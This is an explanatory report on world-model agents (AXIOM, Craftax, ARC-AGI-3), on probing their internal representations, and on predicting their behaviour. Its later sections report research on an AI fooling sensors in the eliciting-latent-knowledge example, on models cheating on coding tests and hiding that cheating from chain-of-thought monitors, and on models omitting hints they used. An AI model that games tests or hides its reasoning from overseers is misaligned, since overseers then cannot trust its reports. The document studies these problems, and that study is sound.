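Active inference's best-known result on learning from little data is AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (*AXIOM*, 2025) built it from four mixture models, without neural networks or backpropagation. A mixture model represents data as coming from several clusters, called components, and estimates which component each item belongs to.

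1. The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects. Each pixel is five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. Each object gets a position, a colour, a width and a height.
2. The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to every similar ball.
3. The transition mixture model is a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share. Each motion has the form x′ = Dx + b, where x is the object's current state and D and b are numbers that define the motion.
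4. The recurrent mixture model selects the motion. Each of its components describes a situation, such as a ball close to a paddle while the agent moves left, and gives probabilities for the next motion and the reward.

To predict the next frame, AXIOM matches each object, along with its nearest neighbour and the agent's action, to a stored situation. It then applies the motion that usually follows. AXIOM represents a bounce, for example, as a switch from one straight-line motion to another. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of predicted frames, called a rollout.

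AXIOM starts with few components and adds more as it plays. For each new item y, it calculates a score ℓ for every existing component, which is the log probability that the component gives to y, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about that component. It assigns y to the best component if

max ℓ ≥ log p₀(y) + log α

Here p₀(y) is the probability of y under an empty component, and α controls how readily the model adds components. If no component passes, AXIOM creates a new one from y alone. It can therefore record the effect of a collision from a single example.

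To generalise from separate incidents, AXIOM tries merging pairs of similar components in its recurrent mixture model every 500 steps. It keeps a merger if the model predicts rewards and motions at least as well as before on data it generates itself. Suppose the agent has lost points when a ball landed at three places along the bottom of the screen. Merging the components for those incidents produces one that also covers the places in between, where the ball has never landed.

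### Planning with expected free energy

An active inference agent has no future sensations to work with when it plans, so it replaces free energy with expected free energy, which it calculates from its own predictions. In AXIOM's planner this amounts to

G = −Σₜ 0.99ᵗ × (expected reward + 0.1 × information gain)

and the agent selects the plan with the lowest G. Information gain measures how much a plan would change the agent's probabilities for the situations in the recurrent mixture model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities after the plan and before it. Rare situations have a high information gain, which shrinks as the agent revisits them.

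Suppose a familiar plan has an expected reward of 1 and an information gain of 0. If we ignore the discount, its G is −1. An unfamiliar plan has an expected reward of 0.9 and an information gain of 2, so its G is −1.1 and the agent tries it. After a few tries, the information gain has dropped to 0.5 and G has risen to −0.95, so the agent goes back to the familiar plan.

AXIOM plans much as V-JEPA 2-AC does. It considers 512 action sequences at a time, each 32 steps long, and simulates each sequence three times. In active inference theory, the reward term is the log probability of outcomes the agent prefers. The AXIOM planner that Heins and colleagues describe adds up predicted rewards instead, so in practice it is close to ordinary model-based reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring.

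### Ten games, 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created. The games resemble simplified arcade classics, with single-colour shapes and two to five actions, and they give a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, and BBF, a model-free agent built to learn from little data. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

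| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

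AXIOM had a higher average than both other agents in six games. It won easily on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but its leads on Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. It tied with one of the agents on Aviate and Jump. Heins and colleagues write that it scored higher than or level with both agents in every game, but in their own results it scored below both on Cross and Drive.

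BBF and DreamerV3 did not always catch up with AXIOM, even with ten times as much play. On Gold, both improved over 100,000 steps but levelled off below AXIOM's result at 10,000. On Hunt, BBF eventually reached about AXIOM's level, while DreamerV3 stayed close to random play. DreamerV3, unlike BBF, has a learned world model, so a world model by itself wasn't enough.

AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. Planning added a quarter to half a second per step, while BBF does no planning.

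### Curiosity and collisions

The results in the last column of the table fit poorly with the case for active inference. Information gain distinguishes AXIOM's planner from one that only pursues reward, but removing it raised the average in eight of the ten games.

Cross, a game in which the player has to get across a road and loses a point for each collision with a car, shows why. At first the agent knows little about collisions, so they have a high information gain, and AXIOM keeps running into cars. Neither AXIOM nor the version without information gain played well, but the latter stopped trying to cross after being hit a few times, which gave it the best score of any version.

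This is a problem for the fourth claim in the safety argument, that a system that needs less data will make fewer real-world mistakes as it learns. The claim depends on every step being about equally risky. An agent that looks for informative events may need fewer steps and still have more accidents, because accidents are informative. In Heins and colleagues' games, a collision loses the agent one point. The designer of a delivery robot would have to set the penalty for collisions high enough in advance to outweigh what the robot could learn from them.

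Information gain did help on Bounce, and Heins and colleagues expect it to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find. This is plausible because the games they tested give frequent feedback and need little deliberate exploration.

Merging components made a larger difference. Without it, AXIOM's average dropped from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. In both games the player moves freely around the screen, so what the agent learns in one place has to apply elsewhere. But merging hurt performance on Cross. The version without merging stored each position on the road as a separate situation, so the top of the screen remained unfamiliar and the agent explored it.

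### How much knowledge did the designers build in?

AXIOM learns the details of each game within assumptions its designers built in. They assumed that a scene consists of separate objects, that each object moves in straight-line segments, that only the nearest other object affects it, and that an object's slot, once empty, cannot fill again.

One of Heins and colleagues' experiments suggests how much such knowledge helps. AXIOM normally has to learn how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the researchers set that distance by hand, the average reward rose in nine of the ten games, including from 180 to 234 on Explode and from −68 to −18 on Cross. On Cross, the gain was larger than the gap between AXIOM and DreamerV3.

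The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions. The same team designed both, and every game has a few plain objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. The experiment is good evidence that correct assumptions save a lot of data, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agent could learn in environments that violate its assumptions, or discover the right assumptions itself. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions, and regard learning them from data as the way to handle harder domains such as Atari and Minecraft.

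VERSES's earlier *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* proposes a harder test, which is to match people on real Atari games after 10,000 frames, or about 12 minutes of play. The test excludes games with very rare rewards or long storylines. An early version of the system played Pong almost perfectly within that limit, though the results varied a lot with the random seed. VERSES does not appear to have published results for a full set of Atari games since. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), which places AXIOM in a wider family of models, treats learning a model's structure and parameters together as the open problem for scaling.

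An agent can also get its assumptions from pretraining instead of having them programmed by hand. OC-STORM, another object-based agent that Heins and colleagues discuss, uses a vision network pretrained on other images to identify objects. Such an agent can handle scenes more complicated than coloured squares, but any fair count of its training data should include the pretraining images.

Agents that start from objects also predate AXIOM. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described a theory-based agent that assumed games consist of objects of various types, with rules for what happens when they touch. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, but it was given a description of the objects and didn't have to find them in the pixels.

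### What people can read and change in AXIOM

The hand-built structure also makes much of AXIOM easy to read. It describes each object by properties such as position, colour and size, so a rollout can be drawn directly as dots moving across the screen. The recurrent mixture model can also be plotted. In Impact, a version of Breakout, Heins and colleagues coloured its components by expected reward and found a red patch along the bottom of the screen, where the player loses a point by missing the ball.

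They also showed that a person can use this to correct the agent. Halfway through training, they changed the colour of every object. AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its scores dropped for a while. When they repeated the test with the identity model set to ignore colour and use only shape, the drop disappeared on Explode. The change made no difference on Hunt and Fruits, because helpful and harmful objects in those games have the same shape.

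This is stronger evidence of readability than a picture, because the researchers predicted what an edit would do and then tested it. Doing the same with DreamerV3 would be hard, because no single number in it is known to stand for colour. But the example was about as easy as possible, because colour was one of the properties the designers had put in by hand and the objects were flat shapes.

The same tests provide little evidence that AXIOM is unusually robust. When the researchers changed the objects' shapes instead, the change had little effect on AXIOM, but the same was true of BBF and DreamerV3. BBF wasn't affected by the new colours either. Heins and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little by then for its performance to drop much.

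### Atari: a model-free agent catches up

The standard test of learning from little data is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. World models did well on it early on. In 2021, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, exceeded the human reference score on the median game. In *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023), Robine, Höftmann and colleagues trained a policy on experience generated by a transformer. The policy outperformed the earlier model-free and model-based agents they compared it with.

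That result stopped looking like a clear win for world models in 2023, when BBF reached a similar level without one. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites BBF as evidence that a well-tuned model-free agent can beat more sophisticated model-based ones.

They also have doubts about the test itself. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Each game also tends to exercise only one or two skills.

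### Craftax: which changes made the difference?

Dedieu and colleagues instead used Craftax-classic, a fast copy of the survival game Crafter. Every episode has a new map, the player sees only the area nearby, and there are 22 achievements, some of which depend on others. The reward is roughly the percentage of achievements an agent unlocks in an average episode.

The researchers first improved a model-free agent by giving it a larger network and a small memory. They then built a world-model agent around it and made a series of changes. The table gives the reward after a million steps.

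| Agent | Reward (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier model-free agent | 46.9 |
| Improved model-free agent | 55.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 53.2 |
| Basic transformer world model | 31.9 |
| … trained on real as well as simulated experience | 43.4 |
| … with a separate code for each square of the map | 58.9 |
| … with codes that never change once added | 65.0 |
| … predicting all squares of the next frame at once | 67.4 |
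| Human expert | 65.0 |

The final agent, which used a world model, was the first to beat the human expert on this measure. But the simple model-free agent had already beaten DreamerV3 with only 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The basic world-model agent did far worse than either.

Encoding each square of the map separately gave the largest gain, raising the reward by about 16 points. Craftax draws its world as a grid of 9 by 9 squares, each 7 pixels wide, and the researchers cut up the image along the grid lines. The fixed codes, which added 6 points, also work best when the cuts match the grid. These two changes account for more than half of the improvement over the basic world model. Both build in knowledge of how the game draws its images, and a camera image of a street has no such grid.

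The final agent still beat the improved model-free agent by 12 points, and the difference between them is the learned world model. That advantage depended on how the agent used the model. When Dedieu and colleagues trained the policy on simulated experience alone, the reward fell to 55.0%, about the same as with no world model. When they let the agent practise in the simulation from the start, before the model had trained on enough of the game, the reward fell to 33.5%, well below the result with no world model.

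The human comparison also calls for some care, because a million steps is far more play than a person needs to learn the game, and the average reward favours an agent that reliably unlocks the easy achievements. On a second measure, which gives more weight to rare achievements, the final agent scored 27.9%.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, compares more directly how efficiently people and AI learn. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of this kind. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things.

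The score for a level depends on the number of actions h that a good first-time human player needed and the number a that the AI system took:

score = (h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that took a person 10 actions and an AI system 100, for a score of 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the person can score at most 115% on a level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves.

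When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.51%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record by July, at 7.78%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

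These scores depend heavily on the software around the model, called a harness. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Another harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the latest results, which show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with its reasoning preserved. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

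Language models, which LeCun considers a dead end, now learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. They do use a world model to do it, though. ARC Prize observed Astra turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has a language model identify the objects in a game, write the rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it, with no change to the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues allowed a second attempt, with more reasoning, at games where the model scored below 80, and kept the better result. This helps the score but is unlikely to explain the 82-point gap.

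The explicit world model may not be the only reason for these results, since other changes also raise scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled from two changes alone: retaining its reasoning and compacting long conversations to fit its context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses with short runs of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. The agent scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design choices rather than to any one component.

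Astra's 99.9% run used few actions but cost about $19,000. The model also started with an enormous amount of prior knowledge from its training, as people do from their lives. ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system can adapt what it already has to a new game. The best systems now match or beat people by that standard, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much data it took to produce them.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the need for ablations

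An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network from 2025, shows why ablations are needed before crediting a result to brain-like design. It has two connected modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, modeled on the different speeds at which brain regions work. With only 27 million weights, it did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles that each come with a few worked examples.

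ARC Prize then tested where the performance came from. Its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, which scored within about five percentage points of the original even though nothing had been tuned for it. Much of the gain came from a loop that fed the network's answer back to it for refinement. The developers had said little about that loop, and it has no particular connection to the brain.

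Later work supports the same conclusion. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public puzzles, a score Vakde describes as level with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's.

AXIOM's developers tested versions without information gain or merging, but those versions kept the object-based description. The most useful missing test would give BBF the same list of objects that AXIOM works from. If BBF then learned Gold in 10,000 steps, AXIOM's fast learning would be due mostly to the object description and very little to active inference.

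### The model, the assumptions or the stored experience?

When training data is most limited, built-in or previously learned knowledge seems to save the most data. AXIOM's large gains came in games that fit its assumptions, and setting one distance by hand improved its results further. In Craftax, matching the system to the game's grid improved results more than adding simulated practice to a good model-free agent. DreamerV3, which had a world model but no such prior knowledge, learned almost nothing on Hunt.

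The next source of data efficiency is reusing stored experience, which is the easiest to mistake for the benefit of a model. An agent that keeps its past steps in memory can train on each of them many times. Dedieu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an agent that simulated only one step ahead did no better than a model-free agent that replayed its memories. This makes sense, because a one-step simulation from a remembered situation mostly reproduces what the agent has already stored. A learned model can add something through longer rollouts, which can join pieces of experience into sequences that never happened. In ARC-AGI-3, the stored experience is text, and preserving more of it sometimes raised a middling score to a nearly perfect one.

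A learned model ranks third, and the best evidence that it helps an otherwise well-designed agent at all is the 12 points in Craftax. This ranking is tentative because nobody has varied all three factors in the same environment. Their benefits also overlap, since a good assumption makes a model accurate sooner and an accurate model lets the agent learn more from each stored step.

If the ranking is right, the data saving supports world models in general less than their supporters suggest. The saving also depends on built-in knowledge, which only helps where it is true. AXIOM assumes that an empty slot stays empty, which does no harm in games where objects leave the screen for good. But in a warehouse, an agent that had marked a person behind a shelf as absent would leave that person out of its rollouts, and further practice inside the model would not correct the mistake.

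## Can people read what the internal model represents?

People can read a world model directly only if its variables have a meaning by design. AXIOM stores each object's position and colour as separate numbers, so an engineer can look them up. Dreamer's latent states have no such labels, but its decoder can turn them into images. A JEPA usually has neither labels nor a decoder, so researchers train small models, called probes, to recover known quantities from its latent states. Predictive coding doesn't make a network easier to read, because it changes how the network learns but leaves its hidden activities unlabelled.

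The evidence about what a model represents is strongest for AXIOM, weaker for decoded images and weakest for probes. An engineer inspecting AXIOM looks up the same numbers that its planner uses. A decoded image depends on the decoder as well as the latent state, and a successful probe shows only that some information is present.

### Giving variables a meaning in advance

Designers have to choose built-in variables, which is hard outside simple games. The robot planner that Liu and colleagues trained to predict measured physical quantities is a compromise. During training, an extra network had to work out the physical state from two consecutive latent states. It used two because the physical state includes velocities. The planner doesn't need this network, but an operator could keep it running to display positions and speeds. The planner would still rank plans by distance in latent space,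 which could depend on things the display leaves out.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) examines when a JEPA could find meaningful variables without measurements. Under certain assumptions, a suitable training objective recovers the true causes of what the model observes, apart from their order and scale. Each latent number would then track one real quantity, but someone would still have to work out which one. Without those assumptions, a model can predict accurately but fail to recover the causes.

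### What a decoded image can hide

A decoder learns to produce images like those in its training data. If the latent state omits a detail, the decoder does best by drawing whatever usually appears with the rest of the scene. For example, if a warehouse shelf was nearly always full during training, the decoder may draw a full shelf even when the latent state contains no information about the shelf.

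The agent may also ignore what the decoded image shows. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) notes that the decoder lets people inspect predictions but is not used when an agent learns behaviour from latent rollouts. Dreamer's actor can therefore rely on features that barely affect the decoded image.

*Biased Dreams* (2026) started Dreamer-type rollouts from unfamiliar states and found that they drifted towards regions common in training, even where the real physics would not take them there. Models that worked directly with physical measurements became unstable instead, which is easy to notice. Video decoded from the drifting rollouts would probably look most ordinary when the forecast was least reliable.

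A realistic image can also show the wrong result. *MEND* (2026) describes a type of error in which the predicted state is possible, but not after the action the agent took. If the action is to move left and the rollout shows the robot further right, every frame still looks realistic, so a person would have to compare the frames with the action to catch the mistake.

JEPAs usually lack even this imperfect check. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls their opacity a structural consequence of leaving out the decoder. Researchers can train a decoder afterwards, but it will fill gaps in the same way.

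### What probes have found

The simplest probe is linear. It estimates a quantity as w · z + b, where z is the latent state and training sets w and b. Its score is usually

R² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Scores can also be negative.

The best-known early example in game-playing AI is AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, such as the balance of material. But researchers can use probes to find only the concepts they think to look for. Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that were missing from human play and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters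 got better at solving such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, so people can learn at least some of its unfamiliar concepts.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied probes to two world models trained on Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on one of them, IRIS, recovered the paddle's position and the player's score almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels. The ball's position is a better test, because a probe on the raw pixels scored below zero for both coordinates, while the probe on IRIS scored 0.85 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position.

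Zhang then pushed IRIS's internal state along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses this information. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to random directions, since a large enough push in almost any direction may disturb a prediction. Zhang also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball had moved the right way.

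*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study the internal representations of V-JEPA 2. About a third of the way through the network, the probes' accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, rose suddenly from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%. Probes could first read the direction a ball was rolling at the same depth, but they could read its speed earlier.

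However, the network spread direction over roughly 40 to 50 dimensions rather than storing it in a single variable. When the researchers edited only one of these dimensions, the direction the probe decoded was still more than 80 degrees off target on average, compared with 90 for a random direction. Editing all of them together brought the error below half a degree. This is good evidence that people can read and edit the information, but the experiment tested only whether the edits changed what the probe decoded, not whether they would change how a robot acts.

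### Information that the agent may not use

A probe is most misleading when it accurately reads information that has little effect on the agent's behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) explains the usual check, which is to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The change must be selective, because damaging the whole state would also affect behaviour.

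Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tried this on a small version of DreamerV3 to find out whether the agent's memory records how often its recent predictions have been wrong. That would support the claim that world models can detect when they are unreliable. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a probe found such a signal, in effect a count of recent surprises that gives older ones less weight. Removing this signal changed the probe's reading far more than removing any of 50 random directions did.

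However, the agent's next-step predictions did not clearly get worse in any of five training runs. Two attempts to use the signal to correct the agent's estimates of future reward also failed. The hardest test compared states with equal model surprise but very different accuracy in reconstructing the scene. The probe ranked a randomly chosen pair correctly 72% of the time on the cart task, but only 32% to 40% on a pendulum. So the memory contains a record of past mistakes, but there is little evidence that the agent makes much use of it.

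Agents with similar probe scores can also differ widely in ability. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working JEPA agents on PushT, the block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the physical state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but the agents' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) suggest a stricter standard. A faithful world model must keep the full physical state, and the latent state it predicts must match the one it gets by encoding the actual next observation. They measure the second condition by running the model forward without new observations (a rollout) and calculating R² between the predicted and encoded states. In a simulated cart-and-pole test, they added noise to the predictions but left the state perfectly readable. Probes still scored 1,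 but the rollouts were inaccurate and the planner earned less reward.

They then tested three kinds of trained agent. The table shows two of them on the cart task. TD-MPC2 plans with a latent world model but also learns a policy and a value estimate, while LeWorldModel relies on planning alone.

| Agent and input | Rollout match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 83.4% | 878 |
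| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, physical state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

When TD-MPC2 was trained on images, its rollouts were almost useless after 30 steps, yet it performed about as well as before. When the researchers removed its policy, value and reward networks and planned with the world model alone, the versions trained on images did much worse on this task and on a pendulum. The other networks had been compensating for a bad world model, so someone who inspected only that model would have been studying the part that contributed least to the agent's success.

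LeWorldModel had the opposite problem. Its rollouts were accurate for 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that. All the environments were simple and deterministic, so the results don't show that every world model behaves this way. But as counterexamples, they do show that high reward is poor evidence of a faithful model.

### A good map and bad directions

The taxi experiment mentioned earlier is the most famous case of good behaviour with a bad internal model, though it has since become more complicated. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with some variation, and some from random walks. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and probes identified the current intersection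 more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated the same place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a model should allow the same next turns after both. The random-walk model passed this test about half the time, and the shortest-route model 10% of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors alone did not seem to explain the result.

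The weakness showed when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 51% of its trips still valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

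Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model used this map, they edited its internal state to place the taxi next to its destination, then checked whether the model chose the turn that would finish the trip from there. It did so in 93% of test cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection.

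The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Its mistakes occurred when, on trips much longer than those in training, the signal for the true position weakened and the signal for a wrong intersection dominated. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This corrects the original conclusion about the random-walk model but largely supports it for the others. By the same measure, the shortest-route model reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections, even though it gave excellent directions. The random-walk model is the harder case for someone inspecting an agent, because they could read its map, confirm that it was right, and still miss the agent's confusion about where it was.

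### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a world model is accurate and contains the information people need, they still need a reliable way to extract it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

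The system's predictor takes the current camera footage and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A planner tries many sequences and selects one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere.

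The obvious fix is to add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

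| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage convincingly | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first two rows, because people would label the third row incorrectly. Both reporters therefore get the same training score. If people also mislabel some of the training examples, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. With a human simulator as the reporter, the planner can again select plans that fool the camera.

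V-JEPA 2-AC has the same basic design, so an action that made the camera image resemble the goal photograph could score well regardless of what happened out of view. Current models are far from planning such a deception. Most of the failures above happen earlier, when the model loses information or predicts badly, and a reporter can't recover what the predictor doesn't represent.

One reply is to install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues agree is sensible but expect to fail against sufficiently complex plans. Another is that real networks are much messier than the probabilistic models in their examples. They answer that a method should at least work in the tidy cases, and that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier. They also set a very high standard by requiring a method that works in the worst case. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but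 not how often it would.

Others proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the footage. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations that a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

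*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that gives feedback based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because the two reporters in the table behave identically wherever people can check. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a network's internals, or methods that usually work but offer no guarantee.

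There is some encouraging evidence that people can read what a model represents internally. As *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. But the researchers could check the probes because they knew the right answers, and people could not do that in the vault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes telling a language model during training how reliable its evaluator is, across a range of reliability, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This leaves the original problem of whether the answers stay honest beyond the range that people can check.

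### Written reasoning and latent plans

Unlike latent world models, language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before acting. A person or another AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this opportunity to monitor models is valuable but fragile. On hard tasks, a model often needs the text as working memory, so a plan to do something harmful may have to appear there. They warned that developers could lose this opportunity by training models to produce reasoning that looks good, or by moving to architectures that reason in latent space.

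Experiments suggest that monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful but fragile. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. In December 2025, however, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that most of the leading models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, that longer reasoning made monitoring easier, and that reinforcement learning at current scale had not made it much harder.

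Planning in latent space loses most of this. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner records no reason for choosing one plan over another except that the chosen plan's predicted state is closer to the goal. If it is closer because of an irrelevant patch of the image, the record does not show that.

One advantage of latent plans is that they give a faithful, if limited, record of why the planner chose an action. A planner that ranks rollouts by score chooses an action because its rollout scored best, whereas a language model may write down reasons that had little to do with its answer. This advantage shrinks when the planner relies heavily on a learned policy, as in TD-MPC2.

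A world model written as a program can be both readable and faithful. In the Schema harness, for example, people can read the rules that the language model wrote, and the planner runs those same rules. But such a program is much harder to write for a camera's view of a busy warehouse, the kind of setting latent world models are meant for.

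## Does an explicit model make behaviour easier to predict?

If an agent plans with an accurate world model, an observer can predict its next few steps better than from its current situation alone. This advantage shrinks over longer periods, and an observer with a good model of the environment can predict some model-free agents just as well.

An observer can forecast what a planner will do by reading its winning rollout. If the agent keeps no plan, the observer can run a copy of it inside a world model and watch. Either forecast depends on three conditions:

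1. The agent carries out the plan, or behaves in reality as it does in simulation.
2. The model is accurate in the states the agent will actually reach.
3. The observer can get the forecast, and react to it, before the agent acts.

### Forecasting moves in Sokoban

The most direct test comes from Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. They trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each:

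- MuZero searches with a learned world model.
- Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns how to search instead of following a fixed method.
- DRC is model-free. Its network repeats its calculation several times before each move, and it behaves as if it plans.
- IMPALA is model-free and shows no sign of planning.

Chung and colleagues then trained a separate network to forecast each agent's next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. When the network was given only MuZero's current state and action, its forecasts were correct 40% of the time. Adding the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most often raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plan, so the researchers added those agents' internal activity instead, which improved the forecasts only moderately.

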